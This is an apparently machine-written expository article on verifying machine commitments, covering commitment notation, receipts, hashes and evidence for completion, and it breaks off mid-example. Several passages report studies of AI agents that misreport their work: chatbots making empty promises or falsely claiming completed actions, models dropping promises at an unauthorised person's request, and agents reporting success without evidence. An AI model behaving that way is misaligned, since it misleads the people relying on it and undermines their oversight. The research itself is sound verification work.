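# Verifying that machines kept their commitments: receipts for obligations and the detection of omissions

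## What is a commitment made by a machine, and when has it been kept?

Robots, connected devices and software agents now take on duties towards people and each other, such as delivering an object, holding a temperature, sending a report or making a payment. Verifying such a commitment means establishing afterwards, from evidence, whether the machine did what it undertook to do. The main obstacle is that the machine doing the work usually also writes the record of it. For example, a delivery robot might undertake to bring a medicine parcel to locker 4 by 14:00, to keep the parcel below 8 °C, and to tell the pharmacy within five minutes if it cannot.

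A commitment is an undertaking by one party to another to bring about or maintain a stated condition, often by a deadline. A robot that commits to a delivery for a pharmacy, for example, takes on several duties. Each duty that can be checked on its own is an obligation. The robot, together with the software that runs it, is the executor, and the pharmacy, which is owed the delivery, is the creditor. The verifier decides from the evidence whether the robot met each obligation, judging them separately because the robot can meet one and fail another. The verifier may be the pharmacy itself, an insurer, a court or another program.

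### The form of a commitment

Research on multiagent systems, in which programs built and run by different parties interact, has a standard notation for such undertakings. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, write it, following earlier work by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent becomes true. Where machines do the work, the debtor is the executor. Suppose the pharmacy has to load the parcel by 13:30. The robot's delivery duty is then

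C(robot, pharmacy, parcel loaded by 13:30, parcel in locker 4 by 14:00)

The patient who will collect the medicine is the beneficiary of the commitment, not its debtor or creditor. Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems* distinguishes the creditor from the beneficiary. If a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a package to a customer, the merchant is the creditor and the customer is the beneficiary. The distinction matters when somebody wants to call the delivery off, because the creditor has the power to do so.

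The consequent is a condition in the world, and the notation does not specify who must bring it about. If a porter carries the parcel the last twenty metres, the condition still holds at 14:00 and the commitment is satisfied. This makes verification easier, because the verifier needs evidence only about the locker, not the route. Singh warns against writing a party's internal methods into a commitment, partly for the same reason. If a merchant undertook to supply the oldest cello string in its inventory, an outsider would have no practical way to determine whether it had done so. A verifier can work with "below 8 °C at the sensor inside the box" but not with "handle with care".

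### From creation to discharge or violation

A commitment passes through a few states, and a specific event marks each change. The table follows the life cycle that Telang and his co-authors define, except that it omits suspending a commitment and reactivating it later.

| State | What leads to it | The robot's delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | The debtor creates the commitment while the antecedent is still false | The robot accepts the order at 13:00 |
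| In force ("detached") | The antecedent becomes true | The pharmacy loads the parcel at 13:20 |
| Satisfied | The consequent becomes true | The parcel is in locker 4 at 13:52 |
| Expired | The antecedent can no longer become true | 13:30 passes and the pharmacy has loaded nothing |
| Released | The creditor lets the debtor off | The pharmacy withdraws the order |
| Cancelled | The debtor withdraws while the commitment is still conditional | The robot withdraws at 13:10, before loading |
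| Violated | The antecedent has come true and the consequent no longer can, or the debtor withdraws from a commitment in force | 14:00 passes and locker 4 is empty, or the robot withdraws at 13:40 |

Withdrawal appears twice in the table because its effect depends on timing. The robot's withdrawal ends the commitment without a breach if it comes before loading, but is a breach if it comes after. Discharge is the event that ends an obligation through fulfilment, release or valid cancellation, although Singh uses the word only for fulfilment.

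Software can compute these states. *Tosca* (2017), a paper on running commitments over message protocols, gives a short example in Cupid, a specification language. A merchant's quote creates a purchase commitment. If the customer pays within ten time units of the quote, the commitment comes into force, and the merchant discharges it by shipping within five time units of the payment. If the customer does not pay in time, the commitment expires. The merchant violates the commitment by failing to ship in time after the customer has paid.

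The program infers all of this from messages, so a missing message can change the result. If someone deletes the payment message from the record, the same rules will return "expired" instead of reporting a breach, even though the customer paid and the merchant never shipped. The robot's case has the same weakness, because without the loading event, an empty locker at 14:00 looks like the pharmacy's fault.

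### Why the machine's intentions do not count

Singh argues that a commitment exists independently of what the agents intend or believe. Earlier work in artificial intelligence had treated it as something inside the agent, such as a settled intention or a belief that both sides share. In Singh's main example, an airline sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. It owes every ticketed passenger a place, but it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. If 20 passengers fail to appear, nobody has a complaint, and if everyone turns up, the airline pays compensation. In either case the commitments existed from the moment of sale, whatever the airline planned. In another example, Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera only to keep her from buying elsewhere, and Alessia suspects this. The offer still binds Bianca, and Alessia can file a complaint, which she could not do if the commitment were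 a belief they shared.

The argument is, if anything, stronger for machines, because a verifier cannot reliably tell what a robot "meant", and two programs with quite different internals can send the same acceptance message. But more than one party can observe and record public events, such as an order being accepted, a parcel being loaded or a locker door closing. The parties may still disagree about whether a given exchange created a commitment, but that dispute is also about messages.

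An account based on public events also covers promises that could never have been kept. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that answer "I'll remind you tomorrow" when they will not run again until the user writes. They define a commitment as empty if nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out the promised action in time. Their benchmark tested models in five configurations on 293 requests, such as reminders, callbacks and monitoring jobs. Four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools and no information about their own runtime. That figure counts false claims of completed action as well as empty promises. GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger commercial model, failed in 4.4%, though it also judged its own replies. Giving the open-weight models a short statement of what they could and could not do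 after the conversation nearly halved their failures when no tool could have served the request. The statement made no difference when a scheduler was available and the model only had to call it.

Whether a commitment is empty depends only on the configuration when it is made, which is useful to a verifier. If the robot's route runs through a basement without radio coverage, the robot cannot keep its duty to send notice within five minutes there, and an inspector could find that out before the robot leaves the pharmacy.

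### Who can end the duty early

A release discharges an obligation only if it comes from somebody entitled to give it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this entitlement standing. It belongs to the creditor, anyone the creditor has named to decide, and anyone the operator's policy authorises. Rank does not confer standing, so a junior colleague named by the creditor may have it when the creditor's manager does not.

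One study tested six language models in 1,440 scripted workplace chats in which an assistant promised one person something and a later message called it off. With no policy in place, the small Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the person it was promised to had directly cancelled it, usually having acknowledged the cancellation a few turns earlier. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an unrelated colleague told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel largely corrected the larger models' errors but did little for the small model. When the agent kept a ledger of its own commitments, four of the five models tested stopped carrying out promises they had been released from.

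An entry in the robot's record that reads "order cancelled, 13:35" is therefore not enough to show whether the robot kept its commitment. If the message came from the pharmacy, the robot owed nothing at 14:00. If it came from a ward assistant with no authority over the order, the robot breached its commitment by leaving the locker empty, even though it was obeying an instruction.

### Obligations to achieve, to maintain and to notify

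The robot's duties differ in what breaks them. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, gives exact definitions, developed for checking business procedures against regulations. Picture the robot's trip as a numbered sequence of steps, and let an obligation o be in force from step n to step m. Then:

- an achievement obligation is violated if o is false at *every* step k with n ≤ k ≤ m;
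- a maintenance obligation is violated if o is false at *some* step k with n ≤ k ≤ m.

The two definitions differ by one word, which determines whether a single observation can prove fulfilment or breach. Delivery to locker 4 is an achievement obligation. A single trustworthy observation of the parcel in the locker at 13:52 proves that the robot met it, whereas proving a breach requires knowing that the parcel was absent the whole time up to 14:00. The cold requirement is a maintenance obligation. One trustworthy reading of 11 °C proves a breach, but no single reading can prove fulfilment. Neither can a series with gaps, because a parcel whose temperature is recorded every ten minutes could spend nine minutes in the sun between readings.

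It is debatable whether every lapse should count as a breach. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, in *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, propose a looser reading, in which a debtor that lets the condition lapse may restore it. Someone who undertakes to keep a lawn green, for example, has not failed when the first brown patch appears. This reading is less suitable for medicines, which a lapse can spoil. It is also hard to verify, because in their life cycle a commitment becomes violated when the condition is false and the debtor *believes* that it will not become true again, and an outside party cannot observe that belief. A written tolerance, such as "never above 8 °C for more than ten minutes in total", gives the executor similar room, and an outside party can check it with a thermometer.

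The duty to notify is an achievement obligation whose deadline runs from a trigger. In *COMODO*, a system for monitoring delegated commitments, Kafalı and Torroni (2018) distinguish absolute deadlines, such as 14:00, from relative ones, such as a bank's duty to verify a payment within three days of the customer making it. The robot has five minutes from the moment it cannot deliver. That moment could be when a wheel jams, when the robot's software concludes that the jam is permanent, or when 14:00 arrives. Only the last is visible to everyone. A careful contract would therefore also require notice to reach the pharmacy by 14:05 if the parcel is not in the locker at 14:00.

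A vague warning at 13:00 of possible delays would not replace this notice. Governatori calls an obligation non-preemptive when nobody can fulfil it before it comes into force. His example is an Australian telecommunications code that requires a supplier to acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days, which the supplier cannot do before receiving the complaint. A proper notice also does not excuse the robot from making the delivery. If it reports a jammed wheel at 13:40, within five minutes of the jam, it has met its duty to notify, but twenty minutes later it will break its duty to deliver unless the pharmacy releases it from that duty.

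Some duties, which Governatori calls perdurant, also remain in force after they are breached. For example, a supplier who misses the two-day limit for acknowledging a complaint still has to acknowledge it. A patient who needs the medicine presumably still wants it at 14:20, so the delivery duty should be perdurant too. The contract may also require compensation for a breach, such as a refund, and Governatori counts a process with compensated violations as compliant overall. But the refund is a separate obligation with its own evidence, and it does not change the verifier's verdict that the parcel was late.

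A commitment to do something needs a deadline before anyone can show that it was broken. "The robot will bring the parcel to locker 4" can never be proved false by events, because the parcel might still arrive later. In their 2019 article, Telang and colleagues use the proposition "The package has arrived by 11am". If the package has not arrived at 10:30, the proposition is false but could still become true. If it has not arrived by 11:00, the proposition is permanently false. Proving this from the absence of a message is harder, since messages can be slow and clocks can disagree. If a maintenance obligation, which requires keeping a condition true, has no end point, a verifier can detect a breach but can never confirm that the obligation has been met.

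### When one machine hands over to another

Few deliveries involve only one machine. Kafalı and Torroni describe an online shop that owes a customer delivery between hours 12 and 36, and a courier that owes the shop the same delivery between hours 31 and 45. If the courier delivers at hour 40, it keeps its own commitment, but the shop breaks its commitment to the customer. The customer may not know about the courier until something goes wrong. So a verifier who finds a late parcel has to trace the chain of commitments back before naming the party in breach.

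Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GenCoord*, tie both duties to the handover itself. Their agents work in Minecraft, a game in which players gather and process materials, and each agent holds task information that its partner cannot see. One agent might know that an order calls for a crafting table, while only the other knows which of them has to make it. Instead of discussing the job in ordinary language, the sender proposes a division of work: the steps it will perform and the steps it asks its partner to perform afterwards. Software checks that the two halves fit together, for instance that both name the same item and quantity, and only then does a commitment exist. In Singh's notation the result is a pair:

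C(sender, receiver, true, handover verified)

C(receiver, sender, handover verified, final outcome reached)

The sender's duty is unconditional and ends when the receiver verifiably has the goods. The receiver's duty is conditional on the same event, so it begins when the sender's ends. The system stores the handover as an event that stays valid after the receiver has used up the materials. This makes sense for lockers too. If the patient collects the parcel at 14:10, an empty locker at 15:00 is no evidence that the robot failed to deliver it.

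The tests used eight task templates in which a fact known to one agent changed the destination, the recipe, the allocation of work or the next step. After each run, software inspected inventories and objects in the game world to check the transfer and the outcome. Small local models of 0.8 billion parameters, trained for the purpose, completed all 128 test tasks whether they used the compact notation, a more verbose structured format or free-form dialogue. Compared with free-form dialogue, the compact notation reduced the median time to reach a commitment from 7.13 to 2.27 seconds and cut traffic between agents by 92.8%. A larger hosted model from DeepSeek completed 768 of 768 trials with the compact protocol and 766 with dialogue, but dialogue produced 2.8 times as much output. On unfamiliar templates, commitments that covered several steps succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with 91.3%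 for step-by-step commitments.

A verifier who reports that a commitment was kept has not shown that the original task succeeded, because an agent can fulfill a commitment to do the wrong thing. When the experimenters gave the agents a legal but wrong response about who should process the material, the agents fulfilled all 403 commitments they formed, but the original task succeeded in none of 480 trials. In a separate set of runs that began from written task descriptions, 2,198 trials failed after the agents had formed a commitment. In 2,181 of those, the agents had faithfully carried out the wrong assignment, and the other 17 failed in execution. Similarly, if a clerk types locker 4 when the patient has been told locker 7, the robot can keep its commitment and the patient will still go without medicine.

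These results come from pairs of agents in unchanging worlds, with reliable messaging and no sensor errors. The checking software could also read the true state of the game, which the agents could not. A pharmacy has only a locker, perhaps a thermometer, and whatever the robot sends.

### Kept, broken or undetermined

The states in the life cycle describe what happened, but a verifier has only evidence of it and so needs three verdicts: kept, broken and undetermined. An obligation is kept if the evidence shows that the executor fulfilled it, and broken if the evidence shows that it did not and no valid release or cancellation intervened. Otherwise it is undetermined, which should be an ordinary outcome. Suppose the locker's own sensor registers the parcel at 13:52 and the temperature record has a gap from 13:25 to 13:40. The delivery obligation is kept, but the cold obligation is undetermined,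 even though the delivery was prompt and the readings on either side of the gap were good.

*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly cautious design for teams of AI agents. The agent that did the work submits evidence of the outcome, and the agent that delegated it checks that evidence against an agreed completion criterion before the commitment counts as discharged. Every change of state requires verified conditions and evidence. A commitment therefore stays open when an agent merely claims completion, and also when proof is merely missing, because marking it "violated" requires evidence too. The quality of the verdict depends on the quality of the check, which is done by another language-model agent working from what it receives.

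### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

Much of the evidence about machines reaches a verifier as files, and three tools protect files against later tampering.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. According to *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (Dang, 2012), digests are used to detect whether a message has changed since its digest was computed. NIST, the US standards institute that issued the standard, calls a hash function secure when it is computationally infeasible to find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. If the pharmacy holds the digest of the robot's temperature file from 14:00, it can detect whether someone changed an 11 to a 7 that evening.

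A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key. The signer computes it with that key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Chen, Moody and colleagues write in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* that a signature reveals unauthorised changes and authenticates the signer, and that the recipient can use it to demonstrate to a third party that the claimed signer produced it. This makes it hard for a robot's operator to disown a signed delivery message.

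An append-only log is a list that a machine can add entries to, but whose existing entries it cannot change or remove without detection. In a common design, each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so changing the entry for 13:25 would break every link after it. The hashes also fix the order of the entries.

These tools provide integrity, meaning that entries have not changed since the machine wrote them. Integrity is different from completeness, which means that every event of the relevant kind is in the record, and from truth, which means that the entries are accurate.

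### Three ways for the evidence to fail the creditor

At 14:00 the robot is stuck behind a closed fire door, still carrying the parcel. The pharmacy can learn different things from the record depending on which of three failures has occurred.

A machine may fail to do the work, and the record may show it. For example, the robot logs the closed door, sends its notice and reports no delivery. That record is enough to reach a verdict of "broken" on the delivery without cryptography.

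The robot's report may be false. Suppose its software marks the job as complete when the robot reaches the building, and sends a signed message that the parcel went into locker 4 at 13:58. The signature is valid and the log is intact, but they only show that the message hasn't changed since the software wrote it, and it was already false then. To find the error, the pharmacy needs other evidence about the locker.

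The obligation may instead be missing from the record. The order may never have entered the robot's job list, it may have entered without the cold requirement, or somebody may have left out the loading event. Every entry in the log can then be true and unaltered, and a verifier checking the list will mark each obligation on it as kept. No entry on that list covers the parcel in the robot, and the pharmacy will notice the omission only if it kept its own list.

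## What must a receipt contain to show that one obligation was met?

Suppose that at 14:00 the robot sends the pharmacy a signed one-word message, "delivered". The signature ties the message to the robot's key, but the pharmacy cannot tell which parcel the robot means, which locker it used, or how its software reached that conclusion. A message like this is a receipt, a (usually signed) record that states that the executor met a particular obligation or took a particular action. It is a self-reported receipt because its content and signature both come from the executor. A receipt needs more fields than this to support the verdict "kept", and which fields it needs depends on what "delivered" means.

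### Five meanings of "done"

When the robot's control program orders the arm to put the parcel into locker 4, "done" can mean five different things, each of which can be true while the next is false.

| Statement | Evidence for it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program sent the command | An entry in the program's log | The arm's controller is offline |
| The controller received the command | Its acknowledgement | The arm never moves |
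| The arm executed the command | Motor and gripper readings | The gripper closes on air and the parcel stays in the robot |
| The action had its effect | A camera image or weight reading from the locker | The parcel belongs to another patient, or it arrives at 14:20 |
| The effect met the obligation | A comparison of the effect with the agreed parcel, locker and deadline | The pharmacy ordered the wrong thing |

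Many interfaces report only the second or third statement, which readers can easily mistake for the fifth. *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* (Morrow and Sogomonian, 2026) describes an industrial control system that carries out a configuration change, after which a service that depends on the change fails to restart. Whoever issued the command still receives a success message, because the message confirms only the dispatch. *Outcome Binding for Authorized Actions and Independently Observed Effects* (Schrock, 2026) distinguishes the same statements for sites that adjust their electricity use at the grid's request. The controller's acknowledgement shows that it accepted the instruction, but evidence of the megawatts delivered has to come from a meter.

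A program can also mistake a success for a failure. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADF-EA* that a timeout may follow an action that has already succeeded. If the arm's acknowledgement is lost, the parcel may be in the locker anyway, and a program that treats a missing acknowledgement as failure will send the robot to repeat the job.

Li and colleagues also distinguish a condition on the current state from a condition on the history. Seeing that a door is open does not show that a particular command opened it. The robot's delivery duty concerns only a state, but a duty such as "the robot must unlock the cabinet once, and only once" concerns events, so a photograph of the cabinet cannot show whether the robot met it.

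### The fields of the robot's receipt

A receipt for the delivery could have the eight fields below. The last column gives a false conclusion a verifier might draw if that field were missing.

| Field | Entry | False conclusion without it |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation: identifier and hash | Order 5521, duty 1, with the digest of the agreed text | The receipt also covers the cold requirement, or a later version of the order with a 15:00 deadline |
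| Condition | Parcel in locker 4 by 14:00 | "Task successful" means delivered, when the software checked only that the robot reached the building |
| Object | Parcel P-308 | Any parcel in locker 4 is the right one |
| Attempt | Second try, begun at 13:46 | A picture from the first try, after which the robot took the parcel out again, proves the second |
| Observed subject | The inside of locker 4 | A picture of the robot's empty tray proves that the locker is full |
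| Time | Observed at 13:52, signed at 13:53 | A late delivery was on time, or an old observation is current |
| Evidence | Digests of the locker image and the weight reading, and where to find both | The robot's word is enough |
| Signer | The robot's key, in the role of executor | The locker itself confirmed the delivery |

The first field needs both the order's identifier and its digest. The verifier uses the identifier to find the order and the digest to check that nobody has edited the wording since the parties agreed to it.

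*When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an error caused by leaving out the condition, found in test records at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company. The test required a visible QR code on the final screenshot. The software took the screenshot but did not check it for the code. It recorded "screenshot succeeded" and gave the test the status PASS, although the image showed a menu and no QR code. The same record was also flagged for human review, so the company had not accepted the result outright.

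The time field may have to hold an interval. In Li and colleagues' simulation, one device had to heat something to between 79 and 81 °C. The evidence had to be three consecutive readings, one second apart and none older than 20 seconds, from a sensor with a different provider from the heater's. The robot's cold requirement would need a longer series of readings, along with the start and end of the trip and the interval between readings.

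Schrock proposes that the parties list the expected effects in advance and name the type of source that must sign the report of each one: the executor, a system of record such as a database, or an independent observer. In the electricity example, the controller may report "dispatched", but a revenue meter must report "at least 5.000 MW". An observer counts as independent only if its key and the organisation controlling it differ from the executor's. However, the verifier has to declare who controls what, and Schrock acknowledges that this declaration does not prove independence.

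Morrow and Sogomonian offer a shorter list. Their receipt contains an identifier for the requested action, its context (the actor, the chain of parties who delegated the task, the inputs and the time), the claimed outcome, a reference to evidence about the signer, a timestamp and a signature. A verifier first checks the signature, then whether the signing machine was in a trustworthy state, then whether the receipt matches the expected request and no other. The fourth step is to compare the claimed outcome with outside evidence, though they concede in the draft that this may not always be possible.

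The outcome in this format is whatever the executing system asserts. The format has no separate field for the observed subject, the condition or the evidence, though a system could put them in the free-form description of the outcome. It leaves the recipient to compare the result with what somebody asked for. Morrow and Sogomonian suggest that a receipt tied to the restart check would close the gap in their industrial example, but this holds only if the system runs the check and reports it correctly.

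Both documents are individual Internet-Drafts, proposals that their authors submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and neither is a standard. The draft by Morrow and Sogomonian reached its stated expiry date on 6 October 2026. Schrock's draft was written at a company that develops a protocol of this kind and has been tried only in a reference simulation.

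### Binding the fields together

Eight correct fields are of little use if somebody can take them from different receipts. A genuine locker photograph from Monday and a genuine order from Tuesday do not together show that an obligation was met. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for software agents that look things up and answer with citations. A citation and an activity log can both be valid without showing that the logged run produced the cited claim.

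Their receipt joins four things: the exact claim in the agent's answer, the passage that supports it, the version of the source that the agent had access to, and the ordered list of events up to the answer. The software hashes them jointly. Leaving out details of formatting, the calculation is

D = SHA256(label ‖ events ‖ claim ‖ position of claim ‖ references ‖ source versions)

where ‖ means "followed by", SHA256 is a standard hash function, and most of the entries are themselves digests. If anybody moves the claim to another answer or swaps the source for a newer version, the recomputed value no longer matches.

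In tests with 1,280 such substitutions, the checks caught 1,275. The joint hash caught 99.2% of the cases in which a claim had moved, compared with 18.0% for keeping a citation next to a log and 22.7% for giving both the same run number. When the experimenters switched off any one check, detection of the substitution it covered fell to between 1.6% and 6.3%.

A second test shows the limit of this protection. Starting from 16 valid receipts, Hu and colleagues made 144 structural changes, such as altered quotations, reordered events and missing evidence, and the software rejected every one. They also wrote 16 misleading claims that shared many words with the cited passage. The software accepted all 16, because the hashes were valid and the rule for judging support only counted shared words. A stricter rule also compared numbers, names and dates and looked for contradictions. On 384 pairs of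 claims and passages that people had labelled, it reduced the share of unsupported claims accepted from 32.3% to 7.3%.

The method also assumes that the software recording the events is honest. A joint hash would stop the robot's operator from attaching Monday's photograph to Tuesday's receipt after the robot had issued it. It would not stop the robot from choosing the wrong photograph in the first place. (Chaining successive receipts by hash helps with a different problem, receipts that disappear.)

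### Evidence from the wrong device

Machines sometimes choose the wrong photograph when judging whether an obligation was met. In the case that prompted the study by Liu and colleagues, a payment terminal prepares a contactless interaction, a mechanical arm brings a phone close to the terminal, and the phone should open an application page. One obligation in the test concerned the phone's screen, but the software judged it from a picture of the terminal.

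Liu and colleagues found the mistake in all four groups of devices they inspected. In one group the obligation passed although the phone was still showing its home screen, and in another it failed although the phone was showing the right page. In a third, the phone's screenshot could not be taken, yet the software returned a judgement from the terminal's picture. In the first group another check happened to fail, so the test as a whole did not pass and the error did not show in the overall result. That is a good reason to issue a separate receipt for each obligation.

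Liu and colleagues propose that the verifier decide whether a picture counts as evidence before checking whether it shows the right page. The evidence must come from the right subject and the right attempt, and if the obligation concerns a particular object or action, the evidence must match that too. There must also be a check that tests the condition, and the evidence must support the whole conclusion. For example, a payment page on a phone shows what the phone displayed, but it doesn't show that the bank settled the payment. If any of these requirements is not met, the obligation stays undetermined.

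With one phone and one picture, a label is enough to make the match. It gets harder when several attempts share an identifier. Liu and colleagues tested this with artificial payment records that led from a touch on the terminal through the payment request and the backend's decision to the phone's screen. They reused a small set of identifiers throughout, so that one touch could seem to lead to several outcomes. The test's rule allowed each record to support only one later record. For a later record q, the candidates were

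E(q) = {p : p is unused, key(p) = key(q), time(p) < time(q)}

and the rule chose the most recent one. In one example, two touches had the same key. One ended in a successful payment and the other in a refusal. The claim under test belonged to the refused touch, but a judge who simply looked for a plausible path from that touch to a success could find one, by borrowing the other customer's payment.

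The study covered 12 independently generated scenarios (12 random seeds) with 2,304 claims, of which 1,532 should not have passed. Three methods judged the same records under the same rules:

| Method | False passes | Correct passes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| A language model matches the records and judges them | 160 | 76.30% |
| A program matches the records, the language model judges them | 5 | 99.09% |
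| A program does both | 0 | 100% |

The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the full written rules each time. Most of the improvement came from giving it the matches, so its difficulty was working out which records belonged together rather than reading the outcome. The fully automatic method made fewer false passes than the unaided model in 11 scenarios and tied in one. Its perfect score shows only that the program applied the matching rule, because the correct answers came from a generator that followed the same rule. Nobody has yet tested whether real payment records follow it.

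Liu and colleagues then tried the approach on physical devices, with a different program. They ran 40 episodes across four procedures (starting and stopping an app, opening an app by touch, a membership step and a payment) and judged two claims in each. The program agreed with the reference labels on 76 of the 80 claims, or 95%. It passed all 27 claims that should have passed, but also three of the 53 that should not have.

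Two of the three false passes came from a single membership episode, in which the first step reported failure but the expected pages appeared later. The human reviewers marked the claims as blocked, while the program passed them because the pages were visible. Either judgment is defensible, depending on whether the claim was "this page is visible" or "the procedure worked", and the written instructions did not specify which. The third false pass concerned a touch by the mechanical arm. An audit later found that its reference label contradicted the study's own rule that a touch already proved by a receipt still counts if the photograph fails. Correcting that label leaves two false passes.

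The field results support a narrower conclusion than the headline figure suggests:

- Only one of the 20 payment claims was a true pass. The other 19 were blocked or uncertain, so the program's perfect score on payments mostly reflects its ability to recognise that a payment could not be confirmed.
- The planned comparison with a language model failed, because the model had not received the full rules. When it later received them, it reached 96.25% accuracy with two false passes, slightly better than the program.
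- All three false passes came from one of four device groups, and the groups shared hardware, so the error rate could be quite different elsewhere.
- The method does not detect a dishonest source. It can confirm that an image belongs to a given step, but not that the camera took it at that moment or that the software read it correctly.

Liu and colleagues have not released the data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

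### Who may report success

For a robot, the source of the evidence matters as much as its label. *ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) separates roles in the software that runs the robot. A language-model planner proposes one physical action at a time. An interface outside the model's control checks the action and sends it to the simulator or robot, which returns the tool's own result, a separate environment receipt and a new observation.

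The interface accepts an official success only from a trusted receipt whose execution and session numbers match the current call, which rules out a receipt left over from an earlier attempt. A planner's statement that the task is finished is not enough, nor is a tool's return value of "success". After every physical action, the planner must also wait for a new observation before taking any step that depends on the result. If three attempts to get an observation fail, the system stops. After a timeout, it assumes that the action may have taken effect and checks before trying again.

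Chen and colleagues ran 400 simulated manipulation episodes with GPT-5.6 Luna as planner and counted 56 successes, all confirmed by official receipts. Another 24 episodes ended with a status report from the agent and no official success, and they counted as failures. (A simpler set of tools with a stronger planner solved 117 of 130 tasks within five tries, again by the simulator's own verdict.)

A simulator can issue trusted receipts because it tracks the exact position of every object. Physical robots have no such record, and Chen and colleagues note that task completion often has to be established with sensors, models that check the result, or human judgement. Their tests on a real arm are at an early stage and do not establish a success rate. One recording shows the arm putting a sponge on a tray from start to finish. In another, the arm grasps and carries a bell pepper, but the camera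 angle does not show whether the pepper ends up in the basket. Chen and colleagues do not claim that it did, and a verifier with only that recording would have to return "undetermined".

### A guarantee with five assumptions

Li and colleagues go a step further and prove that, under certain assumptions, their system never authorises a false claim of completion. The system, built at Huawei, gives each capability of a device a contract with four parts: when the agent may use it, what effect it should have, what evidence would establish the effect, and what to do after an interruption. Verified effects go into a ledger as certificates of the form

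c = (o, i, φ, t, ν, ℓ)

with the operation o, the attempt i, the condition φ, the time t at which the condition was evaluated, the version ν of the contract, and the trail ℓ of evidence. This is close to the robot's receipt above. A device's acknowledgement never creates a certificate by itself. The system authorises a claim of completion only if valid certificates cover every required obligation, no relevant outcome is unresolved, and no action still under way could undo the result.

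The proof relies on five assumptions:

1. The written conditions correctly express the obligations, including whether each concerns a state or an event.
2. Whenever the system accepts evidence for a condition, the condition really holds at the time in question.
3. The initial evidence is sound, and the system withdraws certificates that have stopped being valid before it relies on them.
4. Every relevant action and every claim of completion passes through the system, and the agent cannot overwrite its records.
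5. Meeting all the listed obligations amounts to achieving the goal.

The ledger starts out sound. Sending commands, revising plans and receiving replies add no certificates to it. Only accepted evidence adds them, and that evidence is correct by the second assumption. Invalid certificates are removed before anyone uses them. So when certificates cover every obligation, every obligation holds.

For a verifier outside the system, nearly all the difficulty is in the second and fourth assumptions. If the robot's operator supplies the sensor, runs the ledger and writes the receipt, the pharmacy has no independent reason to believe either assumption. The theorem is still useful because it shows that the pharmacy should ask about the sensor and about actions that could bypass the ledger.

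Li and colleagues also prove a negative result. Suppose a machine must dispense exactly one dose and loses its connection just after the command, so the dose may or may not have come out. If nothing the controller can ever observe distinguishes these two histories, no controller can guarantee all three of never falsely reporting success, never dispensing twice, and eventually succeeding in both histories. If no dose came out, the controller cannot truthfully report success, so it must eventually try again. But it observes the same thing in the other history, so it tries again there too, and the patient gets a double dose. More careful software cannot solve this without either an additional observation, such as a dose counter, or a dispenser that recognises and ignores repeated commands.

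The experiments used 17 combinations of requests and faults to compare the system with direct control and with the team's own versions of two published checking methods, ToolGate and Verified Tool Calls. The faults included missing evidence, outdated evidence, and evidence about the wrong object. The task could legitimately be completed in 14 of the combinations.

| Result | ADF-EA | ToolGate | Verified Tool Calls | Direct control |
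|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with the goal met (of 14) | 14 | 9 | 14 | 13 |
| Completed with adequate evidence (of 14) | 14 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Accepted as complete with the goal unmet (of 17) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Verified Tool Calls achieved the goal every time, but in two cases the evidence was not good enough to show it, which accounts for the gap between the first two rows. Another test produced the same gap on purpose. A simulated robot arm moved an object to its target twice, with the same three skills and the same 52 control steps, but the experimenters withheld the final evidence the second time. The system correctly refused to report completion, because without that evidence it had no way to confirm that the object was in place. All of these tests were simulated, so the experimenters could look up the true state afterwards.

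### Obligations that no single receipt can show

So far the obligation has had an effect that somebody could observe. Suppose the pharmacy also gives the robot the patient's name and the locker code, and the contract requires the operator to delete both within 30 days and not to disclose them to anyone. The operator can send a signed receipt that reads "record deleted, 3 December, 09:00". The receipt may be accurate about one file on one disk but omit a backup. No photograph or weight reading can show that a copy does not exist.

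*On Obligations*, by Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, defines which obligations a verifier can observe. The verifier in their model is a program called a reference monitor, which releases data and watches what happens next. An obligation is observable if it concerns the monitor's own state and actions, or messages that another party sends to the monitor. All other obligations are unobservable, such as deleting a file on one's own computer, whereas paying the monitor a fee within a fixed number of days is observable. The monitor can therefore observe the operator's deletion receipt, which is a message, but not the deletion itself.

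Whether an action can be observed depends on who is verifying it. A pharmacy that hears only from the robot cannot observe the delivery either, but it can have the locker send a message when a parcel arrives, whereas nothing similar can confirm a deletion.

Hilty and colleagues also separate obligations with a time limit from those that must hold indefinitely. "Delete within 30 days" has a date on which somebody could check, but "do not distribute further" and "use only for statistical analysis" have none. Limits on use raise a similar problem. If a film may be played at most five times, an example from Hilty (2007), receipts for five plays don't prove that there was no sixth.

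The monitor cannot check an unobservable obligation directly, so Hilty and colleagues propose three ways to replace it with obligations that the monitor can check.

The first is to reserve the right to demand evidence later. In their worked example, government agency A gives citizen data d to agency B, which must delete it within 90 days. They write the original obligation as

@B [F≤90 delete(d)]

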